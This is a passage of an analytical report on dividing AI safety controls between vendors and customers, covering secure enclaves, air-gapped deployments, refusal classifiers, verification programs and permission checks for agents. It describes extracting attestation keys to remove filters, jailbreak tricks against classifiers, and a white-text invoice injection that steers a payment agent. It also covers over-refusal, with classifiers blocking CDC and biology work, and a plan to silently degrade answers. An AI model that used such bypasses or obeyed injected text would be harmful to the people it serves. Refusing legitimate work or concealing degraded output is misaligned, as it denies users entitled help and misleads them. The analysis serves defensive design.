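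In the test on chat messages, the team used Llama Guard 3, an open-weight classifier, as the guardrail, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe content. The proof would still have been valid for the 46% it missed. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also practice against it until something gets through.

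Because the platform doesn't measure the private agent, an agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the protected area might bypass the wrapper's guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not executable code. That would rule out many useful enterprise agents, unless they run their tools elsewhere. The team also called the language model and Llama Guard through outside services, so the report proves only that the wrapper contacted those services, and users have to trust the answers. A vendor supplying a whole server could avoid this by putting both models inside the protected area.

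At a customer's site, the insurer would produce the proofs and the vendor would check them. A proof for each response would give the vendor evidence after the fact that the guardrail ran, without revealing the text, because a report contains only a hash. But an insurer that bypassed the guardrail would produce no proof for those responses, and the vendor would notice only if it knew how many proofs to expect. Tying the decryption key to the guardrail is stronger because it prevents the model from starting without the guardrail. The two methods also work well together, since the proofs give an auditor a record to check.

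### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

All of this depends on the processor protecting secrets from someone who can open the case. In 2025 several research teams showed that Intel and AMD server processors can leak secrets when an attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the parts for one of these attacks, TEE.fail, cost under $1,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, so an attacker can learn secrets from the resulting patterns without breaking the encryption directly. A full repair requires new hardware.

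The most valuable secret is the key that signs attestation reports. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. A customer with one could sign a false report that the protected software is running, and the vendor's service would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The customer could then copy the weights and remove the filter. Nvidia's GPU protection fails when the processor's does because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, it inherits the processor's security assumptions and lets the confidential virtual machine configure the GPU. SecurityWeek reported that attackers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads without any of the protections.

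The chipmakers reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD took the same position and planned no mitigation. Goodin (2025) reported in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia excludes them too. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

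The makers have a reasonable case for a cloud host's data center, where guards and locked cages keep most attackers away from the memory and the host has a reputation to lose. Their case is much weaker for a server in the insurer's building, where the vendor wants to constrain the party with physical access. Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how well the owner protects the machine physically. It also offers an extra memory-integrity mode on newer processors against one of the attacks, Battering RAM. Google's documented server uses processors from a generation that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. This doesn't show that anybody has extracted Gemini from one, but the hardware alone shouldn't settle whether the model is protected.

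Some attacks don't require opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract a root secret from an older AMD server chip, so vendors also have to decide which generations of hardware to keep accepting.

Confidential computing is therefore good protection against an ordinary administrator who wants a filter gone, and against an intruder who has broken in over the network. It is weaker against an organization willing to take a server apart. A vendor can narrow that gap by keeping the hardware in a trusted company's data center, as Cirrascale offers to do. (Proposals to check where exported chips are would address a related problem, and a later section covers them.)

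### What the vendor loses at an air gap

The connected version of Gemini stops within about half an hour if its heartbeat is missing. An air-gapped server has no heartbeat, and Google could not send a signal to the machine if it learned that a customer was misusing the model or that a filter had a serious flaw. Google's terms let it suspend or terminate the use of its models if the customer breaches the security rules, and they require the customer to delete the models when the contract ends, but someone on site has to carry out these steps.

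That person need not be the customer's employee. The same terms make Gemini available only as part of a Google-operated service, which the customer uses through an API and may not download. People acting for Google therefore handle some tasks that are done over a network connection elsewhere. This is a real control, but it is slower and depends on the customer letting them into the building. The customer must restrict physical and digital access to the models to a few designated people, track custody of the hardware and promptly report any security breach.

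Filters that aren't updated also become less effective over time, because attackers keep finding new ways to disguise requests. Cirrascale's customers can get a new version of the model through a brief private connection or, if they never allow one, by having the whole server swapped. Swapping servers is workable for a yearly upgrade but poorly suited to urgent fixes. For software that customers operate themselves, Google's terms require them to install each new release within 30 days of notice. A similar deadline for filter updates would make sense wherever the vendor doesn't install them.

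A sovereign cloud is run by a local company so that a foreign vendor or government can't interfere. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reported in November that operators of one such service, Google Cloud Dedicated, can run it for 12 months without any connection to Google and can block updates. Google plans to add Gemini to the service but has given no date. A European bank could reasonably see the power to refuse updates as the point of the product, but the same power would let an operator keep a filter that is known to be broken.

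The vendor also loses sight of how people use the model. Google's gateway logs every call, but at an air-gapped site those logs stay with the customer. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) advertises on-premises Gemini as usable "without limits, tracking or surprise costs". Most customers will welcome that for good reasons, but it means that nobody at the vendor can monitor for misuse, and the people who could fix a filter don't learn when it fails. The same issue arises with Anthropic's Claude models on classified government networks.

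### Older precedents: weapons and software licenses

Arms exporters have faced a version of this problem for decades. The US Defense Department builds anti-tamper features into weapons it sells abroad or might lose on a battlefield, so that a buyer or an enemy can't easily copy the technology or work out how to defeat it. Its engineers aim to prevent or at least delay reverse engineering, since a determined state with the weapon in its laboratory may eventually succeed. Delay can be very useful if the technology is out of date by the time someone extracts it. The same reasoning applies to model weights, which lose much of their value when a better model comes out.

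But anti-tamper features protect a missile's design and don't control whom the buyer fires it at. The United States relies on end-use agreements and inspections for that. The weapons precedent therefore supports the guarantee about copying weights but provides little support for the one about removing the safety check. It also suggests that a vendor that can't see how a customer uses its model may need a right to inspect.

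Software licensing is closer to what a vendor needs, because it controls whether a customer may keep using a product. Companies that sell to disconnected customers have long used hardware keys, license files tied to one machine, and license servers inside the customer's network. Microsoft's volume licensing, for example, can activate Windows computers from a server the customer runs, and each computer must renew its activation at least every 180 days.

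Customers and pirates defeat such schemes by editing the program to skip the license check, or by setting the computer's clock back so that the license never expires. Skipping the check doesn't help if the weights are encrypted, because the model can't run without the key. Preventing the second attack requires a clock that the customer can't change, either inside the protected hardware or in a separate tamper-resistant device.

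With such a clock, a vendor could lease the model to an air-gapped customer. The decryption key would expire after, say, 90 days, and the protected software would then erase the weights from memory unless someone had brought in a new key on a physical device. The vendor would issue keys only for software with current filters, so the customer would have to update the filters to renew. The vendor couldn't stop misuse already under way, but the expiry date would limit how long a revoked customer could keep using the model or an outdated filter could stay in use.

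Choosing the length of the lease is the hard part. Google's 30-minute limit lets the vendor stop the model quickly but exposes the customer to network faults. Letting the model run independently for twelve months protects the customer from those faults but leaves the vendor without a quick way to stop it. An insurer could probably accept quarterly renewal for an agent that tests its payment server. A hospital or a military command would have more reason to refuse, because if a renewal failed in an emergency, losing the model might do more harm than the misuse that renewal was meant to prevent.

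## Refusal rules: fixed limits and adjustable defaults

Even when a filter is hard to remove, someone has to decide what it refuses. An insurer may want its customer-service chatbot to avoid medical questions, while a hospital using the same model needs it to discuss drug overdoses in detail. Both can reasonably set that rule for themselves, but they should not be able to decide whether the model helps someone build a biological weapon.

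Fixed limits and adjustable defaults differ in who gets hurt if the customer switches the rule off. A fixed limit protects third parties from the customer or anyone using its account, while an adjustable default protects the customer or suits its setting, as rules on tone, topics and medical content do. If the hospital loosens its overdose rule too far, the harm falls on its own patients and reputation, and its doctors may notice. If a customer could switch off a limit on weapons, the
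 victims would be people who never agreed to anything and may not know that the customer exists.

### Why the enforcers should differ

The customer has better information than the vendor about how to set a default, and most of the incentive to use it well. The customer also knows better why its employee is making a request that runs into a fixed limit, but the vendor can't simply take its word, because a customer planning an attack would offer the same reassurance as an honest one. The argument for running a check outside the customer's control therefore applies to fixed limits, but hardly at all to defaults such as a chatbot's tone.

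Refusal rules also have to account for end users, who use the vendor's model but are not its customers. For example, a teenager may mention self-harm to a retailer's chatbot, and the retailer may never have considered that possibility. A vendor can reasonably set a minimum standard for such cases. Any customer may tighten it, and a customer with a good reason to change it, such as a crisis line, may ask the vendor to do so.

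Some rules mainly protect the vendor. Anthropic's Claude Fable models refuse attempts to extract their internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a rival model. They also divert a narrow set of requests about building large language models. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on those requests without telling the user. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded the outcry, after which Anthropic admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible. Protecting trade secrets is an ordinary business interest, but it isn't a safety reason for taking a decision away from the customer. The restriction on building models could be a safety measure, a commercial one or both. A customer can't tell which from outside, but it can at least insist on being told when a restriction has changed an answer.

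### How well a vendor's classifiers perform

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a very small classifier, reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.
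2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight to make the final decision.

The separate model reads the prompt and answer together. Older classifiers judged each on its own, and attackers exploited this by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that used harmless words for chemicals.

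Only a party that runs the model can run this check, because the probe reads the model's internal numbers. A customer on the vendor's API therefore can't build a probe of its own, but a cloud host could run one if the vendor supplied it.

Testers tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions in a set. Nobody found one in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, but one method got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These results indicate how hard the system is to break, but they don't measure the share of harmful requests it stops. The closest available measure is from about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, in which roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone. A live attacker would probably do better, because recorded attacks can't adapt to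 a new defense.

In December 2025 the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. That figure includes correct flags, so the share of harmless queries flagged can't be higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, had reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. The new design accounts for only part of the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system flagged only 0.073% of queries. All of these figures are averages over people who mostly ask about unrelated topics, and a vaccine laboratory would presumably have far more of its queries blocked.

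Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous classifiers, not 3.5% as much as the model itself. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the previous classifiers added about that much, the new system adds a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers didn't measure identical systems.

### What happens when Fable's classifiers fire

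The figures for Sonnet 4.5 don't apply to the Fable models, whose classifiers are deliberately broader. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) reported Anthropic's launch estimate that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in under 5% of sessions. This estimate isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the estimate covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry.

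A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* currently lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for requests about offensive cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for those about biology or building language models. In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic and the user sees a notice. On the API, the customer's developers have to set up the switch. Until they do, their software receives a refusal code and no answer.

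If the insurer has configured the fallback, the insurance engineer who asks Fable 5.2 for a working exploit should therefore expect an answer from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse too. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent investigating a break-in could trigger a block by opening the attacker's script, even if nobody typed anything suspicious.

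Fallback makes a broad filter more tolerable because a customer whose request is mistakenly blocked still gets an answer, though a worse one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The filter still has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that Anthropic considers very likely harmless. Anthropic reported that the new version "would still generally trigger" on dangerous material but didn't say how often it fails to, so customers can't tell whether the filter became less safe.

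Billing for refusals depends on the type of rule. Anthropic charges for some refusals in biology, where it considers its false-positive rates low, so that attackers have to pay to probe the filter. A laboratory can therefore be charged for a biology request that the filter wrongly refused. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before any output.

Forrester objects that customers depend on this control without operating it, and that Anthropic sets its scope and sensitivity with no real public governance. The broad filters also make independent testing harder. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Giving customers control wouldn't be a good answer to either complaint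 where third parties are at risk. Publishing error rates and giving independent testers access would help more.

### A penetration-testing firm

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find their weaknesses. The work can look exactly like a crime, and the permission is in a contract that the vendor's classifier doesn't have access to. Asking testers to confirm each time that they have permission wouldn't help, because a criminal could give the same confirmation.

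Anthropic vets the organization in advance. In October 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* announced three levels of access, because the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work". The terms below come from the *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
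| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

A testing firm needs Red Team Access, and can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can offer other evidence, including at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Work for clients requires separate approval, usually for a service in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and clients receive only the finished results. These rules make it harder for a criminal to pose as a security company, but they also exclude legitimate firms that have just opened.

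Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level, even for approved customers. An earlier version of Anthropic's program separated "prohibited use", such as developing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", which covers techniques that defenders also need. Customers could apply to unblock only the dual-use techniques. So the division between fixed limits and defaults needs a middle category for rules that the vendor enforces but will relax for customers it has checked.

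In this middle category, the customer's administrator usually decides which teams get the wider access once Anthropic has approved the organization. The insurer could give it only to the engineer's security team. Writing exploits falls under Red Team Access, so the insurer would have to show that it has a real testing team and that someone with authority approves each test. An insurer that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock would have to wait, because access there depends on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the split monitoring arrangement that Anthropic is still introducing.

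Vetting establishes who the customer is, but not what it does with each request. A legitimate testing firm can still attack a system its contract doesn't cover. Anthropic therefore requires data retention for most participants to look for misuse (monitoring has its own section), and it may withdraw access at its sole discretion.

### A vaccine laboratory

The same difficulty is more serious in biology. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic notes in explaining its biology safeguards. A filter that blocked all help with growing dangerous pathogens would stop the laboratory's work, but if the filter exempted vaccine research, an attacker could easily pose as a vaccine researcher.

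Fable still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* instead directs life-science organizations to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved organizations can use Anthropic's most capable models for internal research, with safeguards that permit more biology.

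Scientific credentials may not be enough for a vendor to trust a user. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check on his employer.

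A laboratory should therefore need two approvals. Anthropic, as the vendor, decides whether the organization qualifies, because a laboratory can't judge its own honesty and a dishonest one could endanger outsiders. The laboratory then decides which scientists need access, because it knows their projects and already controls who may handle the pathogens.

### A public health agency

A model may refuse requests even when nobody could reasonably doubt the customer's purpose. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reports that in 2025 Claude refused requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that investigates outbreaks.

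The CDC was using the general commercial model rather than Claude Gov, a version for government users, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic told the court that it "worked promptly" with outside partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's mission and expertise. An email in the record, which the order groups with correspondence from December 2025 or later, describes the problem as "now almost resolved", so the complete fix seems to have taken until at least December 2025.

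The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident to defend the decision to label Anthropic a security risk. The court found nothing in the record showing that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer. It is much better evidence that a rule meant to protect the public can unintentionally obstruct people responsible for public safety.

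The order's statement of facts doesn't specify which prompts were refused, or whether a classifier or the model's training caused the refusals. The cause affects how quickly a vendor can fix the problem. An operator can change a classifier's threshold for one account, but a trained refusal may require a different model. Claude Gov shows how far a vendor can reduce safeguards for a customer it trusts. According to the court, its only real-time safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

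The CDC's identity was never in question, and the vendor was able to widen the agency's access without giving every commercial customer the same power, so the case is not a good reason to let customers switch off fixed limits. The problem was the lack of an advance arrangement. During an outbreak, a delay of even a few days could lead to deaths, so vendors should approve public health agencies before they need the access and give them a contact who can lift a mistaken block within hours.

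### Filters that customers set for themselves

The major cloud providers already sell filters that customers can adjust. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails lets customers describe forbidden topics in plain language and choose how strictly to filter violence or hate. Google offers both configurable and fixed filters, which roughly matches the division between adjustable defaults and fixed limits. However, its filter for personal information is fixed, even though some customers, such as insurers, have good reasons to handle names and policy numbers routinely. Microsoft lets any customer adjust how strict its filters are, but customers need approval to turn them off or to have them flag content without blocking it.

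Standard categories such as violence won't cover everything a business cares about. The insurer might want its chatbot to explain what a policy covers but never predict whether a claim will succeed. To enforce that rule with an ordinary classifier, its engineers would have to collect and label many example conversations, train the classifier on them, and repeat much of this work whenever the rule changed.

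In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a written policy. A customer, such as an insurer, supplies both the policy and the text. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a verdict and an explanation. The insurer can change the rule by editing the policy. Because the weights are open, it can also run the model on its own machines without sharing its customers' conversations with anyone else.

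When it released the policy model, OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. A company with heavy traffic could run a filter that needs little computing power on every message and send only doubtful cases to the policy model, much as Anthropic does with its probe. The model's explanations help staff find ambiguous wording in the policy, but they aren't proof of how the model reached its decision.

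The insurer also has to test the filter on its own material, because a score on someone else's messages is weak evidence of how well the filter handles questions about insurance claims. A few hundred real enquiries with agreed answers would make a reasonable test, as long as someone reruns it after every edit to the policy.

None of this would have helped the CDC, because a customer's filter can't override the vendor's prohibitions. If the insurer runs an open-weights model instead, its policy file may contain the only rule against helping with weapons outside the model's training. An administrator could then delete that rule as easily as the one about predicting claims.

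## Permission checks for agents

An agent can do damage without writing anything a filter would block. It can delete the wrong file, email a contract to the wrong client or pay a bill the company doesn't owe. Refusal rules don't help much, because deleting files, sending emails and paying bills aren't dangerous in general. A finance director may be authorized to pay a supplier €48,000 when a clerk in the same office is not, although both would send the payment system the same instruction.

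A permission check enforces a decision that engineers call authorization. This decision depends on facts about the person asking and the thing they want to change. The customer's own systems store these facts, which change whenever somebody joins, leaves or gets promoted. A vendor can write one refusal rule for all its customers because a refusal depends mostly on the content of the request.

### A €48,000 invoice

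Suppose the insurer gives a clerk in its accounts department an agent that reads invoices and prepares payments. The clerk may approve payments of up to €5,000. A car repair shop's invoice for €4,800 arrives, but somebody has added a line in white text on a white background with a "corrected" total of €48,000 and a new bank account. The clerk can't see the line, but the agent reads it, treats it as part of its task and proposes paying €48,000 to the new account. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

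The vendor's classifier receives the text of the invoice and the proposed payment. It may detect the hidden instruction and block the request. But if the attacker words the line like an ordinary correction, the request looks like a company paying a repair bill. The classifier has no record of the clerk's limit. The insurer could write the limit into the prompt, but the classifier couldn't check whether that figure was current.

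The insurer's payment system has the clerk's limit, the shop's registered bank account and a purchase order for €4,800 on file. It can reject the payment without interpreting the invoice, even if no one has noticed the attack.

The check therefore has to run after the agent has chosen an action and before any money moves. Like Anderson's reference monitor, it must cover every payment and use facts that the agent can't edit. The payment system then enforces the decision, whichever service makes it. Telling the agent in its prompt never to exceed €5,000 isn't enough, because injected text can override the prompt.

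In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that a retrieved document may inform a decision without granting any authority. For example, an invoice is evidence of what a repair shop is asking for, but it can't raise the limit on what a clerk may approve.

### The confused deputy

The payment system blocks the €48,000 payment only if it applies the clerk's limit. But the insurer might have given the agent one service account for the whole department, with a limit of €100,000 because directors use the agent too. The payment system would then make the payment, because it falls within the account's limit.

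This mistake is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Norm Hardy, describes how it destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write to files there, which included the billing file. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

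Hardy considers adding a check to the compiler but finds no good one. Blocking the whole directory would stop people who had a right to use it, and blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and could not indicate which one it was using.

Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

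An agent on a shared service account has the same weakness as the compiler, but more people can exploit it. Hardy's user had to be a Tymshare customer, whereas anyone who can send the insurer an invoice can try the white-text trick.

Limiting the agent to its user's authority solves the problem when the user is the clerk, but not when the user is the finance director, whose own limit covers €48,000. The agent should get less than its user's full authority, ideally just enough to pay this invoice to the registered account, up to the amount on the purchase order.

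### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

The general principle is least privilege: a program gets only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels. For the invoice agent they would look roughly like this:

- Tools: the agent has no access to the function that changes a supplier's bank details.
- Calls: it can't use the payment function while its current step is only to read.
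- Arguments: it can't enter an amount above the limit or an unregistered account.
- Data: a search returns the fields it needs and hides the rest.
- Delegation: a helper agent receives no more authority than its part of the job requires.

Companies rarely limit agents to the tools they need. An agent is valuable because it can improvise, so developers are tempted to give it many tools at the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often pick a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

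Delegated credentials are the usual way to attach such limits to a request. When the clerk starts a task, the insurer's identity service could issue the agent a token that names both the clerk and the agent, covers payments up to €5,000 and expires after ten minutes. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends giving agents their own identity instead of letting them impersonate users. The insurer can then also use its logs to tell the clerk's actions from the agent's.

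Some kinds of token let a holder add restrictions before passing the token on, but not remove any. Giving a token a short life limits what a thief can do with it, and also helps when circumstances change. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued action can outlast the approval behind it, for instance if someone withdraws the approval before the action runs. They also describe designs in which a separate program holds the password and carries out only the operation that the user approved. Because the agent never has the password, injected text can't make the agent reveal it.

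Somebody still has to decide how much authority each token carries. If a model decides after reading the invoice, the attacker can influence the decision. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) derive a short-lived certificate from the user's trusted request alone and check each proposed action against it. In their end-to-end runs with real models, the system executed no unsafe actions. It accepted unsafe requests at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts that it never executed. Removing those drafts made the agent substantially less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main difficulty is making the certificate precise enough.

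### The end-to-end argument

A general principle of computer network design also supports putting the final check in the payment system. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the ends of a connection.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network can check for damage at every hop, but a faulty disk or a programming error can corrupt the file outside the network. The application can catch all of these errors by comparing a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) of the stored copy with that of the original. The network's own checks then only reduce the number of retries.

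One network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that their files were safe. But about once in every million bytes, a faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes in its own memory, where no checksum covered them. The errors corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

A vendor's classifier checks a request at only one point, and things can still go wrong afterward. For example, if the connection drops during a payment, the agent may try again and pay the same invoice twice. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" (Saltzer et al.) discusses almost this case. The network can't suppress a duplicate that the application creates, because the duplicate looks like a new message. Only the insurer's ledger shows that the invoice has already been paid. The vendor's check is still worth having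 because it reduces the number of bad proposals that reach the payment system.

Not every safety control belongs with the customer. Saltzer and colleagues call their end-to-end argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and they allow for a network that encrypts all traffic so that a misbehaving user can't leak information. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors uses trust as a criterion for where a function should go. By that criterion, the payment check belongs with the insurer, whose own money is at risk, and fixed limits on weapons stay with the vendor.

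### Bounded autonomy: a test in a business application

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built customer-side checks into a working business application that manages client records, tasks and invoices, and measured the results with and without them. They assume the model is useful but unreliable, so they let it propose actions but never carry them out.

The application's developers write a typed contract for each action. It specifies what kind of value goes into each field, which permission the user needs, how to validate the input and which of the application's own functions makes the change. A request goes through these steps:

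1. The software works out which actions the current user may take and shows the model only those. If a permission check crashes, the action stays hidden.
2. The model chooses an action and fills in the fields.
3. The software checks the permission again, then the required fields and the validation rules. If an email address is missing, the model gets an error naming that field.
4. If a name matches several records, the software returns the candidates and changes nothing until the user picks one.
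5. For sensitive jobs or jobs with several steps, the user sees the planned actions and confirms or cancels them.
6. The application's own code makes the change, subject to the same backend checks as any other request.

Planning runs on a remote service, while the checks and execution stay inside the customer's application. If the insurer put the clerk's limit into the validation rules, the €48,000 payment would fail at step 3, whichever model proposed it.

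Sohail and Haider wrote 25 scenarios, many of them designed to provoke a failure, and ran them on a test copy of the application with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each scenario once with every protection on and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation off. The application's own backend checks stayed on in both runs.

| | Protections on | Three protections off |
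|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with the right outcome | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Harmful changes saved | 0 | 2 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |
| Scenarios needing human intervention | 8 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

They also report that the protected system was 13.5 times as fast as manual work, but they took the manual times from industry benchmarks.

With the permission filter off, the backend still rejected all three unauthorized requests. A company with well-designed software therefore has much of the protection it needs, as long as the agent uses that software instead of accessing the database directly.

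One of the two harmful changes occurred when a user asked the agent to update John's phone number and there were three clients called John. The model changed the wrong client's number and reported success. The backend allowed the change because the user had permission and the input was valid.

The same gap exists in the payment example. An attacker who leaves the amount at €4,800 and changes only the bank account stays within the clerk's limit. To stop that payment, the system has to compare the account with the supplier register.

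The higher completion rate is a less certain finding. Specific error messages clearly helped, because the model fixed an incomplete request in one round instead of three. However, five of the six additional successes came from requests with ambiguous names and from multi-step jobs. Sohail and Haider attribute the multi-step successes to the pause for confirmation. But the unprotected model may have failed because it tried to create an invoice before its client existed, which a developer could fix without asking a human.

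The study is small, covering one application, six actions and one model that is now old, with a single run per scenario. Sohail and Haider argue that repeating a test of a rule written in code wouldn't change the result. That is fair for permission filtering, but the check for ambiguous names depends partly on the model and worked in three cases out of four. They also turned off three protections together, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

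More importantly, none of the scenarios contained injected instructions. A limit written in code should withstand an attacker as well as a mistake. The confirmation step might not, since a clerk who approves dozens of payments a day may click through a bad one. Confirmation also can't replace the limit, because a clerk who confirms a €48,000 payment is approving more than a clerk has the authority to approve.

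### Other designs, and the engines that clouds sell

Other researchers check an agent's tool calls against a separate set of rules. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) checks each action before it runs, using rules such as spending limits. According to Sohail and Haider's summary, attackers who tried to talk the agent into a forbidden action never succeeded under a restrictive policy. This is to be expected, because persuading the agent doesn't change a rule written in code. A policy that also allows ordinary work is harder to write, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that researchers report wrongly denied requests and the burden on users alongside blocked attacks.

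*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, which uses only trusted input to set a limit on an agent's authority for a whole task and stores that limit where the model can't alter it. Sohail and Haider object in general to rules that are separate from the application's own, because someone has to keep the two consistent. Their contracts avoid this problem by reusing the application's rules.

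Checking each call separately can also miss a pattern. Ten payments of €4,800 are each within the clerk's limit but total €48,000. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that keep a running budget, and one, ToolFence, that checks where a sensitive value came from. Such a check could require every account number to come from the supplier register, not an invoice.

Cloud companies now sell parts of this machinery. In December 2025 AWS introduced Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which intercepts an agent's tool calls at a gateway and checks them against rules written in Cedar, a policy language AWS developed. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it, as in XACML's deny-overrides option. The insurer could write a rule that lets clerks call the payment function only for amounts up to €5,000. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each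 agent an identity in the customer's directory, so administrators can control its access much as they control an employee's.

With such a product, the cloud host runs the check, but the customer writes the rule because the host can't supply the clerk's limit. An agent that also holds a password for the payment database can bypass the gateway.

### What the vendor can contribute

The vendor can make the agent less likely to propose the €48,000 payment. In 2024 OpenAI researchers described training a model to rank instructions by source, so that text returned by a tool ranks below instructions from the developer or user. A vendor's classifier can also check the files an agent reads for hidden instructions, including tricks the vendor first saw at other customers.

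Training and filtering lower the success rate of attacks but don't guarantee that every attack fails. If they stopped 99 injected invoices out of 100, an attacker could get some through by sending a few hundred. A €5,000 limit in the payment system blocks every invoice above that amount, so it makes sense to have both.

Vendors also write much of the software that agents run in, and many customers will never change its default settings. When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2025, the program asked for permission before it edited files or ran most commands. Good defaults for an invoice agent would be to start with read-only tools, ask before anything irreversible and keep passwords out of the model's context. The vendor can choose these without knowing anything about the clerk, though the customer can usually loosen them. (Who pays for an unauthorized payment is a question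 for the section on liability.)

### When the customer's checks fail

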